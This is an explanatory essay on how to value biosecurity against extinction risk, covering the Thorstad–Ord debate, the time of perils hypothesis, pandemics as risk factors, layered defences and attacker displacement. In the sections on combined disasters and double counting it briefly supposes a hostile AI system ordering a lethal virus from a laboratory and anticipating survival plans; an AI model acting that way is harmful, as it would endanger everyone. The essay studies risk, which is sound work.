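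Thorstad also objects, in a footnote, that the original method estimates the level of risk and the length of the future separately and then multiplies them, although a riskier world will usually have a shorter future. Suppose there is an even chance that biological risk is 4% in every century, so that humanity lasts 25 centuries on average, and an even chance that it is zero and humanity lasts 10,000 centuries. The average risk is 2% and the average future is about 5,000 centuries, so the method gives 100. But biosecurity is useful only in the dangerous world, where the future is short. Multiplying within each world first and then averaging gives 0.5, so the method overstates the benefit by a factor of 200. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord wrote that this point intrigued him more than the main argument of Thorstad's paper and that he would have liked to see more of it.

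The problem arises because the dangerous world in this example stays dangerous forever. If risk could be high now and low later, biosecurity would be useful in worlds that also have long futures.

### If the danger ends

Defenders of work on extinction risk usually rely on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level. Vasco Grilo gives an example in which total risk is 10% a century for three centuries and then drops to roughly zero. The chance of extinction over those three centuries is 27.1000%. If biosecurity reduces biological risk by 0.01 percentage points in the first century only, the chance falls to 27.0919%.

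The total falls by 0.0081 points, so 81% of the reduction lasts. This is the chance of surviving the other two dangerous centuries, 0.9 × 0.9. If the danger lasts N centuries at risk r, taking d off the risk in one of them lowers the risk over the whole period by

d(1 − r)^(N − 1)

and since nothing threatens humanity afterwards, this is also the fall in its long-run chance of extinction. In Grilo's example, a programme that cost $250 billion and secured a million years of safety would save life-years at 31 cents each. The original method would give 25 cents for the same programme, so here it is nearly right.

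Ord's own estimates are close to this. In *The Precipice*, he guesses that humanity has about an even chance of avoiding existential catastrophe for good. He puts the chance of avoiding one this century at five in six, which implies that if we do, we have about a 60% chance of avoiding one ever after. On those figures, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point reduces the risk over all time by about 0.6 percentage points.

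Thorstad agrees that the hypothesis could make reducing existential risk enormously valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% per century throughout the dangerous period. He expresses the result as a multiple of the value of one century of human life.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
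|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the risk after it ends hardly matters, because humanity will almost certainly not survive that long. A later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, compares humanity to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to spend a great deal on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to make their remaining time as happy as possible.

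People who want more work on existential risk tend to argue that the risk is high, and sceptics tend to argue that it is low. Thorstad concludes from these models that each side may be helping the other's case, because high risk shortens the future that the work would save. Ord replied that he broadly agrees and had made much the same point in *The Precipice*.

But a high estimate of biological risk, b, strengthens the case for biosecurity even under constant risk, because it raises biology's share of the total. A high estimate of the other risks, or of the risks in later centuries, weakens it. A high total risk weakens the case mainly when it lasts for many centuries, and can strengthen it when the dangerous period is short. With two dangerous centuries, the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk is nearly proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the risk per century. That value is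 about eight times larger at a risk of 20% than at 2%, and keeps rising until the risk reaches 50%. With ten dangerous centuries, it peaks at a risk of 10%.

Thorstad makes a related argument against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who valued tiny reductions in existential risk by assuming that humanity could last a billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long at a constant risk, the risk must be below about two in a million per century. Many of the people who quote Bostrom think today's risk is around 100,000 times higher. Ord replies, in his comments on Thorstad's paper, that the programme doesn't have to bring the risk down that far, as long as it gets humanity through this century and there is some chance that the risk falls later for other reasons.

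This answer succeeds against the idea that biosecurity must itself make the future safe. It leaves open how likely the fall is.

### Reasons to doubt that safety will come

Pessimists think existential risk is high because new technologies have given people unprecedented power to destroy. Thorstad argues that future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain how people will quickly learn to control those technologies.

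One explanation for why risk might later fall is that humanity will become wiser. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that the danger came from power growing faster than wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this explanation lacks detail. A united world would have more reason to prevent extinction than any one country has, since a single country counts only its own citizens' losses. But for a country with 5% of the world's people, unity would make the losses counted only twenty times larger, and he thinks risk has to fall by a far larger factor than that. He also doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are.

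Another explanation comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic growth model, in which consumption creates existential risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. Risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but objects that the risks that most worry pessimists, including engineered pandemics, come from technology rather than consumption. Safety research can also create danger, since a technology that deflects asteroids away from Earth could send one towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the expense to others.

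Some people expect settling other planets to make humanity safe. Thorstad grants that it would protect against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but Ord puts all natural risk at 1 in 10,000 this century, a tiny part of his total of 1 in 6. Thorstad thinks a group able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars too. That seems to overlook the journey, since travellers would spend months in a closed ship, long enough for most infections to show before they arrived. Even if the settlement escaped infection, it would have to survive without supplies from Earth. Settlements around many different stars would be much safer, but Thorstad expects those to take many millennia.

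He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period, which may be the most important one and needs separate treatment.

Even if risk falls, it has to stay low. Thorstad points out that a few careless generations can undo the work of thousands of careful ones, and that no generation can punish its successors. Each generation also suffers only a small part of the loss from extinction, since most of it falls on people who come later. Ord called this part of the paper very good. He has suggested a constitution for humanity under which each generation may use only part of a fixed and shrinking budget of existential risk. Humanity could then last for ever because the risks would add up to a limited amount, as in the earlier example of a risk that halves every century.

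These objections show that nobody has explained in detail how risk would fall by a factor of thousands, but not that it will stay at 20%. Ord calls lasting high risk the more contentious assumption, and he thinks it reasonable to assume humanity will last as long as a typical species. He adds that even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus, a sea creature whose family has survived for some 500 million years, would add 1.25 million years to humanity's expected lifespan. This is more than the million years on which Millett and Snyder-Beattie's rounded figure of 10^16 life-years is based. But because nautiluses can't build weapons, their survival is evidence only about natural risks, which Ord estimates are a very small part of the risk humanity faces.

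### Small chances of a long future

If the evidence can't settle whether risk will fall, a funder has to give each possibility some probability. Suppose there is a 99% chance that total risk stays at 20% for ever and a 1% chance that it vanishes after this century, leaving humanity a million years. Biological risk this century is 2% either way, and the $250 billion programme removes 1% of it. A rescued humanity can then expect

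1% × 10^16 + 99% × 5 × 10^12 ≈ 1.05 × 10^14 life-years

The programme has a 1 in 5,000 chance of saving humanity, so on average it adds about 21 billion life-years at $12 each, compared with $250 each if risk were certain to stay at 20%. About 95% of the benefit comes from the possibility with a 1% chance of being true.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to Thorstad's paper, makes this argument with similar numbers. It supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone first. Together these divide the value of preventing extinction by 100, which the reply treats as a small correction when the future could contain 10^52 people.

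The argument is weaker if the future is as small as the original biosecurity estimate assumes. With b at 2%, the programme meets the benchmark of $100 per life-year if the chance of a safe million years is about 1 in 1,300. The model based on wars and terrorism requires a chance between 18% and 50%. On the lowest estimate from pathogen research, no chance is high enough, because a life-year costs $1,600 even if the million years are guaranteed. Justifying the programme on these lower figures would require either confidence that the danger will end or a much larger future.

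The relevant probability is the chance of later safety in worlds where a biological catastrophe would have killed everyone without the programme, since the programme makes no difference in the rest. If engineered pandemics are most dangerous in worlds with weak governments and reckless laboratories, those worlds may be less likely to become safe. If their chance of safety is 0.1% instead of 1%, the cost per life-year rises from $12 to $83. The correlation between risk and the length of the future can therefore greatly affect the cost per life-year, even if the time of perils hypothesis might be true.

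Thorstad accepts that his corrections for later risk shrink if the danger will last only a few centuries, but he expects his third criticism, about the size of future populations, to keep much of its force. He cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Even if all 30 billion lived to 100 and faced no other danger, the survey's 2% risk would put the cost of a life-year at over $400. Ord accepts that the number of people the Earth could support may be a poor guide to how many will live, but he thinks it is probably a better guide than extending today's trends for millions of years. He also expects that adding some chance of permanent decline would barely change the average. That is true if the chance is modest, since even a 50% chance would only about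 double the cost per life-year.

Assuming a larger future can outweigh all of these corrections, but it also makes the argument harder to trust. Grilo assumes a future of 10^28 lives, which he calls conservative. He calculates that even if the time of perils hypothesis had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, $250 billion spent to cut biological risk by 0.01 percentage points would save an expected four lives per dollar. He thinks one in a trillion is too low and uses it only to show how unlikely the hypothesis could be and still justify the spending.

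In the mixture with a 1% chance of safety, the programme has about one chance in 500,000 of securing the long future. People do guard against less likely events, such as a crash on one short trip, by wearing a seat belt. The comparison isn't perfect, since seat belts are almost certain to save lives over millions of trips and humanity has only one future. In Grilo's extreme case, the programme has one chance in 10^16 of securing that future. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, and a tiny mistake about some side effect of the programme could outweigh it.

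In philosophy, fanaticism means letting very small probabilities of enormous gains decide what to do. *High risk, low reward* raises this worry about arguments that human survival might have infinite value, and adds that humans may be able to reach only a finite amount of space. Ord sees a similar problem with finite futures. In his comments on Thorstad's paper, he suggests that the large estimates may be correct as averages but get much of their value from unlikely extremes, and that there is then a decent case against comparing options by their averages.

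*Contra Thorstad* defends the use of averages. It argues that the probability of a vast future would have to fall at least as fast as its value grows to cancel out its size, and that there is no reason to be sure it does. Any doubt leaves a chance of a vast future that isn't vanishingly small, and that chance dominates the average. A commenter answers that expected payoffs in the real world often decline as the promised reward gets larger. Neither argument establishes how quickly the probabilities fall for futures of 10^28 or 10^52 people.

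The reply's reasoning also sets no upper limit on the expected size of the future. After using 10^52 people, it argues that the true average must be far higher, because there is some chance of a still larger, perhaps infinite, future. Another commenter points out that if one action has infinite expected value because infinite value is possible, every other action does too, since the possibility remains whatever anyone does. A funder then can't use expected value to rank biosecurity above anything else.

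If the future is finite but enormous, the options can still be ranked, but the ranking depends almost entirely on how much each one changes the chance that humanity survives every danger. If a future of 10^52 people counts at full value, even a tiny effect of malaria prevention on long-run survival would outweigh the lives it saves directly. The size of the future is the same for malaria prevention and biosecurity, so it doesn't affect which ranks higher. For biosecurity, the change in the chance of survival is the fall in this century's risk multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangers.

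## How a pandemic that humanity survives changes later risks

A pandemic can add to extinction risk without killing everyone. If one killed a tenth of humanity, more than seven billion people would survive and still face threats such as nuclear war and advanced AI. They might be less able to handle those threats than before, in which case preventing the pandemic would also lower the risk of extinction from causes other than disease.

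A pandemic that humanity survives could still raise later risks. Deaths and illness take workers out of hospitals, ports and farms, so output and tax revenue fall. Governments with less money and less public trust find it harder to keep order at home and maintain agreements abroad. Their countries may then be quicker to fight, less able to feed people after a bad harvest, and more willing to rush a dangerous technology into use before a rival does. But none of these effects is certain. An economy may recover within a few years, a government that handles the outbreak well may gain trust, and an exhausted country may have less appetite for war.

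### Pandemics as a risk factor

The Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines the term as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. Ord, who uses the term in *The Precipice*, took the idea from public health. Researchers who study the world's burden of disease count ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks. They also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked, because smoking contributes to several diseases without being one itself.

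A factor's contribution is the current total risk minus the total risk if the factor were absent. Ord's main example is war between great powers. He has suggested that eliminating the chance of such a war might remove as much as a tenth of this century's existential risk, which he puts at 1 in 6. A tenth of that is more than a percentage point. Contributions can overlap, so they don't sum to the total. For example, a pandemic that endangers humanity by starting a great-power war counts towards both factors.

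The extinction risk added by a pandemic that humanity survives is the chance that it happens times the amount by which it would raise the risk from other causes. Suppose such a pandemic has a 10% chance of happening in a century and would raise the risk from other causes by 2 percentage points, from 9.8% to 11.8%. The risk from other causes is then 10% on average, and preventing all such pandemics would lower it to 9.8%. That reduction of 0.2 points is twenty times the superforecasters' 0.01% estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen kills everyone.

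The 2-point figure is a guess, and forecasts for the 10% figure vary widely. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2020) assume that a major pandemic arrives once every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population on average, with larger death tolls less likely. They call these inputs somewhat speculative. Extending their formula to a century gives a 15% chance of at least one pandemic that kills a tenth of the population or more, or 27% if pandemics come twice as often. The superforecasters put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing that many by 2100 at only 0.8%, but that excludes natural diseases.

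Pandemics that humanity survives could add more extinction risk in total than pandemics that kill everyone, because there would be more of them. The superforecasters' medians imply that about one in 80 pandemics of this size would kill everyone. The other 79 would add more extinction risk than that one if each raised later risk by more than 1/79, or about 1.3 percentage points. The biorisk experts' medians imply that one in three would kill everyone, so each of the other two would have to raise later risk by more than 50 percentage points.

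So this route matters most to people who doubt that disease could kill everyone, but many of them also doubt that anything else could. The superforecasters put extinction risk from all causes at 1%, so an increase of 1.3 percentage points would more than double it. The argument works best for someone who thinks that disease alone would almost never cause extinction, but that other dangers are large and depend heavily on the state of the world.

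### How disasters combine

Animal species often decline because of several pressures at once. The black-footed ferret is endangered because it lost habitat and because hunting and plague killed the prairie dogs it eats. In *Combination existential risks*, Brennan (2019) suggests that a combination of pressures could also drive humanity extinct, but grants that the comparison with animals is loose. Brennan describes three ways this might happen.

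Several disasters, one after another, might shrink the population until too few people remain. In Brennan's example, a nuclear war kills everyone outside New Zealand, and then a pandemic and a series of natural disasters strike the survivors. Eventually Allee effects set in, which are the harms a population suffers from being small, such as difficulty finding mates. The pandemic could equally come before the war.

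One event can also set off another that is deadly enough by itself. Brennan imagines climate change raising international tension until it causes a world war or a reckless race to build AI. A pandemic might do the same if countries blamed one another for it. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Compound existential risk* gives a smaller example, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, where they blocked the usual taxi route, and two planes collided on the runway.

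In the remaining kind, extinction requires two failures to happen together. Brennan's example is a hostile AI system, only somewhat more capable than people, that orders a lethal virus from a laboratory. The plan works only because the laboratory's staff fail to recognise what they are making.

An estimate of the chance that nuclear war ends humanity should already include wars that follow a pandemic, so noticing the link doesn't raise the total risk. It does mean that biosecurity can lower part of the risk that people usually assign to nuclear weapons. But when neither disaster would cause extinction alone, a forecaster who works through a list of single causes may leave out the combination.

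Suppose a severe pandemic and a nuclear war each have a 10% chance of happening this century, independently, and that if both happen, the chance of extinction is one in 50. The combination then adds 0.02 percentage points to the total risk of extinction, and preventing either disaster removes all of it. Halving the chance of one leaves 0.01 points, and then halving the chance of the other leaves 0.005, so the second reduction removes half as much risk as the first. The opposite is true of dangers that could each cause extinction alone, where reducing one makes work on the others more valuable. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* points out that the risk of someone releasing a pathogen may be especially high during a conflict between great powers, so the two disasters may also coincide more often than they would by chance.

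### What happened after earlier population losses

The historical record suggests that societies recover fairly well from pandemics, even in regions where plague killed up to half the population. The 1918 influenza killed 4% to 5% of the population in Europe and the United States, yet Martin and Pindyck report that it had minimal effect on output or survivors' consumption. This is evidence against the first step of the argument, at least for a pandemic of that size.

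Survivors of the Black Death earned higher wages because workers were scarce. Martin and Pindyck cite the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth on how plagues can raise welfare over time. Voigtländer and Voth argue that incomes in Europe stayed high for centuries partly because richer subjects paid more tax and rulers spent it on wars, which spread disease and kept the population down. If they are right, the plague led to more war by making governments richer, whereas the usual argument is that poverty causes war.

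The plague of Justinian, in the sixth century, seems to fit the usual argument better. It may have helped reverse the Byzantine Empire's conquests around the Mediterranean and later helped the empire's Arab opponents. Lewis includes it in his 80,000 Hours review but isn't sure it belongs there. Mordechai and colleagues studied papyri, inscriptions and ancient pollen from the period and found that administration and land use stayed roughly stable. The government did issue fewer new laws, but it had just finished a large project to consolidate the old ones. Lewis also suspects that historians have incentives to exaggerate past death tolls. He finds no pandemic that did visible long-run damage to civilisation worldwide on anything near the scale that concerns him.

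The clearest case of disease exposing people to another danger comes from the Americas. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists were a major reason Mexico's native population fell by around 80% during the sixteenth century, and some other groups may have lost as many as 98% of their people. At the same time, the survivors faced conquest by people from societies that the epidemics had largely spared. A modern pandemic that reached every country would leave no society similarly spared, although it could still hurt some powers much more than their rivals.

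Trust may take longer to recover than economic output. The economist Arnstein Aassve and his colleagues used an American survey to study people whose families came from countries hit to different degrees by the 1918 influenza. Their results suggest that survivors trusted other people less and passed this on to their descendants. A lasting fall in trust gives some support to the middle of the argument, but much more would have to happen for it to lead to war.

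None of these societies had nuclear weapons or laboratories that could build a pathogen, so a war caused by the plague couldn't have ended humanity the way a war after a future pandemic might. The historical record is therefore good evidence that populations and economies recover, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the decades of recovery would be now.

### Whether a survived disaster prompts protection

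COVID-19 struck a world with thousands of nuclear warheads and modern biotechnology, so its aftermath is a more relevant guide than the aftermath of older plagues. In *The Precipice Revisited*, written about four years after his book, Ord says he had expected people to unite against a clear and present danger. They did for a few months, then split along existing national and political lines. The World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also did worse than he had expected.

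Ord thinks nuclear risk rose over the same years. He points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the MacArthur Foundation's decision to stop funding work on nuclear risk, about 45% of which it had paid for. He doesn't attribute any of these to the pandemic, though the timing could make COVID-19 look like a cause.

A pandemic that people survive could instead lower later risks by serving as a warning. If it led governments to take precautions that cut other extinction risk by 1 percentage point, then preventing a pandemic with a 10% chance of happening would indirectly raise extinction risk by 0.1 points instead of lowering it, though that would be no reason to let 800 million people die. For someone who thinks a 2-point rise and a 1-point fall equally likely, the expected indirect reduction in extinction risk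 from preventing the pandemic drops from 0.2 points to 0.05.

Ord agrees that COVID-19 was a warning shot, since it helped people imagine an event that upends daily life everywhere for years. Biosecurity specialists expected a burst of spending on defences, followed by neglect as memories faded, and planned how to protect the money, but the burst never came. Ord calls spending on defences against future pandemics disappointing in the United Kingdom and worse in the United States.

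The response was much better in vaccine science. Experts had expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. Thorstad describes this as the first time a vaccine ended a global pandemic already under way. He also says that simple measures such as distancing may have cut cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. The progress in vaccine science is only partly secure. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which were among the first COVID-19 vaccines to reach the public.

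Political change has been slow. The WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. They were still negotiating one of the most disputed parts, an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines, and aimed to finish it by the World Health Assembly of May 2026. The agreement opens for signature only once they have adopted the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

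Ord also complained that research to make pathogens more dangerous was continuing much as before, even though investigators were about evenly split on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Later, in May 2025, a US executive order called for suspending federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

All of these responses concern biology. Work to prevent nuclear war lost much of its funding in the same period, so there is little sign that a warning about one danger makes people guard against the others. COVID-19 killed more than 25 million people by Ord's count, or about 0.3% of humanity. A pandemic thirty times worse might frighten governments into doing far more, but it would also do greater damage to their ability to act.

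### Why poorer survivors may value safety more

A pandemic could also change the value of preventing the next disaster, even if it didn't change the chance of that disaster. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) study disasters that destroy part of what people consume. They measure the benefit of averting one by society's willingness to pay, which is the largest share of present and future consumption it would give up to do so.

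Their simplest example has two dates, today and a later year. Two disasters are certain to strike in the later year unless society averts them, and each halves consumption. Consumption is 1 today, so in the later year it will be 1/4 if both strike, 1/2 if one does and 1 if neither does. Welfare at each date is −1/C, where C is consumption, so a given loss hurts more when people are already poor.

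If both disasters strike, total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. Averting one raises it to −1 − 2 = −3, before counting the cost. Giving up a share w of consumption at both dates divides welfare by 1 − w, so society should be willing to pay until −3/(1 − w) = −5, which gives w = 0.40. If there were only one disaster, averting it would raise welfare from −3 to −2, and the same calculation gives w = 0.33. A second disaster therefore makes society willing to pay more to avert the first.

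A higher background risk of extinction makes biosecurity worth less, because something else may kill the people it saves. In Martin and Pindyck's example, the second disaster leaves everyone alive but poorer. Each disaster destroys half of what is left, so preventing the first saves only 1/4 of a unit if the other also strikes, instead of 1/2. This lowers willingness to pay for prevention, but an extra unit is worth more to poorer people, which raises it.

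Which effect wins depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly the value of an extra unit rises as people become poorer. At a value of 1, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit twice as valuable, which exactly offsets the smaller loss. At 2, as in the example, it makes the unit four times as valuable. The same calculation at three values gives:

| Relative risk aversion | Willingness to pay if there is one disaster | Willingness to pay if there is a second |
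|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 23% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% |

Martin and Pindyck say that work in finance and macroeconomics usually puts the figure between 2 and 5, so the second disaster should normally raise willingness to pay.

Even so, society is sometimes better off leaving a disaster unaverted. It would pay 40% to avert either disaster alone but only 60% to avert both, because paying to avert the first leaves it poorer and makes further sacrifices hurt more. If each costs 35% to avert, welfare is −5 with no action, −4.62 after averting one and −4.73 after averting both, so society should avert only one. In another example, with three disasters, the one society should avert if it can avert only one is different from the two it should avert if it can avert two.

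Extinction doesn't fit this model if we treat it as a disaster that destroys all consumption. When relative risk aversion is above 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so society would give up almost everything to remove even a tiny chance of extinction.

Martin and Pindyck's 2020 paper instead assumes that a pandemic kills some people and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. It values each life at seven times a person's lifetime consumption, a mid-range figure from studies of the risks people accept for money. With relative risk aversion of 3, society would give up about 10% of its consumption to eliminate pandemics that arrive at the rate of the past century. It would give up about 18% if pandemics came twice as often and the economy was also less stable. The threat of economic slumps accounts for 35% to 40% of these amounts, because slumps would make people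 poorer in the future, and losses matter more when people are poorer.

These figures depend heavily on the value assigned to a life, and roughly halve if that value is cut from seven times lifetime consumption to three. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that the higher value implies the US population is worth about $3,000 trillion, about four times what the country is likely to produce over 40 years. But even with a low value of life, US society alone would be willing to pay at least half a trillion dollars a year. By comparison, the entire 2018 budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion.

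The paper also finds that the threat of pandemics raises willingness to pay to prevent economic slumps, and accounts for 13% to 17% of that willingness. This result is less convincing, because it depends on how the model treats the dead. The model counts each dead person as someone who lives on with about a quarter of normal consumption, an assumption that Martin and Pindyck connect to the money people leave to others. A later slump makes these very poor people poorer still, and the model gives their losses great weight. But a real slump can't hurt the dead, so if a pandemic kills people and leaves the survivors as rich as before, a later slump would harm fewer people, and preventing it would be worth less in total.

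## Shared causes, shared defences and displaced threats

Work that lowers biological risk can also raise or lower background risk, n, so the one-period formula needs another term. Total extinction risk is still R = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − n). If n changes as b changes, differentiating gives

dR/db = (1 − n) + (1 − b)(dn/db)

The first term, 1 − n, is the direct effect, the same as when the risks are independent. In the second term, dn/db is how many points n moves for each point b moves. It is positive when the two risks fall together and negative when lowering b raises n, which is displacement. dn/db is multiplied by 1 − b because a change in the other dangers matters only in futures where biology doesn't cause extinction.

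With Ord's figures (b = 3.3%, n = 13.8%), a small reduction in biological risk has these effects:

| Change in n for each point off b | Fall in total risk for each point off b |
|---|---|
| Falls by 0.5 points | 1.35 points |
| None | 0.86 |
| Rises by 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Rises by 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Rises by 0.89 | 0 |
| Rises by 1 | −0.10 (the total rises) |

Displacement cancels the whole gain only if the risk from other causes, n, rises by about 0.89 points for each point cut from biological risk, b. This ratio is (1 − n)/(1 − b), or 0.862/0.967. For a pessimist who puts n at 90%, a rise of 0.10 points for each point is enough, because the direct gain from cutting b is so small.

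Background risk is so large compared with what a real programme achieves that a small proportional change in it could cancel the programme's benefit, even with a threshold of 0.89. Removing 1% of Ord's biological risk lowers b by 0.033 percentage points. A rise in n from 13.79% to 13.82% would cancel that benefit, and an equal fall would double it. No forecaster could detect a change that small, so estimating spillovers requires studying what would cause them.

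The value of dn/db also depends on what lowers b. A vaccine and a peace treaty might reduce biological risk by the same amount, but the treaty would probably reduce nuclear risk much more than the vaccine would.

### Shared causes

A war between great powers could worsen several dangers at once. Governments at war may build biological weapons, neglect laboratory safety or launch nuclear missiles. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) point out in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* that even a war that stays regional can weaken many defences by hindering global cooperation. They also list bad global governance as an underlying risk factor. A state too weak to inspect its laboratories is unlikely to regulate other dangerous technologies well.

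Suppose there is a 50% chance of a great-power war this century. If it happens, b is 3% and n is 18%, and if it doesn't, b is 1% and n is 2%. The averages are 2% and 10%, as in the simplified example. Halving the chance of war lowers b by half a percentage point and n by four points, and the total falls from 11.7% to 7.4%. Measuring only the change in b would miss most of the benefit. The example gives war a far larger role than Ord does.

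A shared cause doesn't make all biosecurity work more valuable. In the same example, a vaccine that halves b whether or not there is a war doesn't change the chance of war, so dn/db is zero even though the two risks are correlated. The vaccine lowers the total by 0.86 points, slightly less than the 0.90 points it would lower it by if the risks were independent, because both risks are highest in the same centuries.

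Some biosecurity work might address the causes that extinction risks share. Mutual inspection of laboratories could build trust between rivals, and a better public health service could make a government more capable generally. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, argues that a civilisation that handles catastrophes well will have more resources, better coordination and better foresight when it faces a threat of extinction. That is plausible, though the aftermath of COVID-19 gives it little support.

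### Shared defences

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide the defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover if it does. A danger causes extinction only if it gets past all of them, so its probability is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then becomes a global catastrophe, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 20%, then p is 2%. Halving any one of the three halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which of them they can halve most cheaply. Taking ten percentage points off g lowers p to 1.6%, while taking ten points off e lowers it to 1%.

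The layers also help to show which biosecurity measures have wider benefits. Prevention measures are usually specific to one kind of danger because dangers begin in very different ways. In DNA synthesis screening, for example, companies that make DNA to order check their customers and compare the requested sequences with those of known pathogens, which does not protect against missiles or asteroids. Resilience measures can help with many kinds of disaster because survivors need food, shelter and some form of order whatever the cause.

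| Measure | Main layer | Help against other dangers |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Prevention | Very little |
| Limits on dangerous information | Prevention | Some, against other technologies that small groups could misuse |
| Monitoring for new pathogens | Response | Very little |
| Crisis government and emergency plans | Response | Much, if the plans cover more than disease |
| Food reserves | Resilience | Much, where war, volcanoes or an asteroid cut harvests |
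| Isolated, self-sufficient refuges | Resilience | Much against failed harvests, little against an enemy searching for survivors |

If a refuge programme removed 5% of every risk in Ord's estimates, the total would fall by 0.81 percentage points, only 0.14 of which would come from the biological part. But refuges may work less well against AI, which Ord thinks is the largest source of existential risk, because an actor who wants nobody to survive can anticipate survival plans, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note. If refuges worked against only a tenth of the non-biological risk, the total would fall by 0.21 points, which is still nearly half as much again as the biological part alone.

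Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Nick Beckstead's argument that new refuges would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. The case for refuges is stronger against a danger that would also reach those groups, such as many years of failed harvests.

Defences can also conflict. *No Place to Hide*, a study of which places could best withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, found that isolation, food self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation helped against many of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need continued trade and cooperation. Nowhere was resilient to everything. An island that closes its borders early may escape a pandemic and then run short of imported fuel or spare parts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that travel restrictions during a pandemic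 might slow research on a treatment but might also happen to obstruct a malicious group.

General preparations therefore protect against the widest range of threats, while the measures most specific to biology act earlier in the chain. The specific measures are still worth pursuing. If screening stops a pandemic from starting, it also saves the people who would have died before anyone reached a refuge. Screening that lowers b by 1 point reduces total risk more than a food reserve that lowers b by 0.2 points and n by 0.5.

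### Counting one danger twice

A hostile AI system might kill everyone with an engineered virus, and a state might release one in a war. Lists of risks usually have separate entries for biology, AI and war, so the same catastrophe can appear under two entries.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance of extinction by pathogen and a 10% chance of extinction by a hostile AI system. Both figures include the 1% of futures in which an AI system uses a pathogen to cause extinction. The figures sum to 13%, but the chance of extinction from either cause is 12%. If DNA synthesis screening halves the risk from this shared route, each figure falls by half a percentage point. An evaluator who adds the two reductions will report a fall of one point, but the total risk has fallen by only half a point.

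Counting these futures only under AI creates the opposite problem, because biological risk is then 2%, the screening doesn't change it, and a funder who looks only at the biology entry will see no benefit. So b here covers every biological catastrophe that causes extinction, whoever or whatever starts it, and n covers the rest. The forecaster's b is then 3%, and n is about 9%.

Published estimates often don't make clear how they count threats that fit more than one category. Williams suggests that biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament may have been thinking of a release by an AI system, so nobody knows how far their biology and AI figures overlap. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify each danger separately by its origin, how it grows and how it reaches the last survivors, rather than giving it a single label. They describe two nuclear wars. One starts with a false alarm and kills everyone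 through a nuclear winter. The other grows out of a conventional war and leaves a civilisation that never recovers and is eventually destroyed by a lesser disaster. Better warning systems would help to prevent only the first, though an ordinary list would include both under "nuclear war".

Blocking the shared route also lowers the total by half a point only if the AI system or the state has no other way to kill everyone.

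### Attackers who switch weapons

The best evidence on switching comes from terrorism. American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how different kinds of attack rose and fell together and how they changed after each new policy. They found that the detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies similarly led to fewer sieges but more assassinations in the long run. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one.

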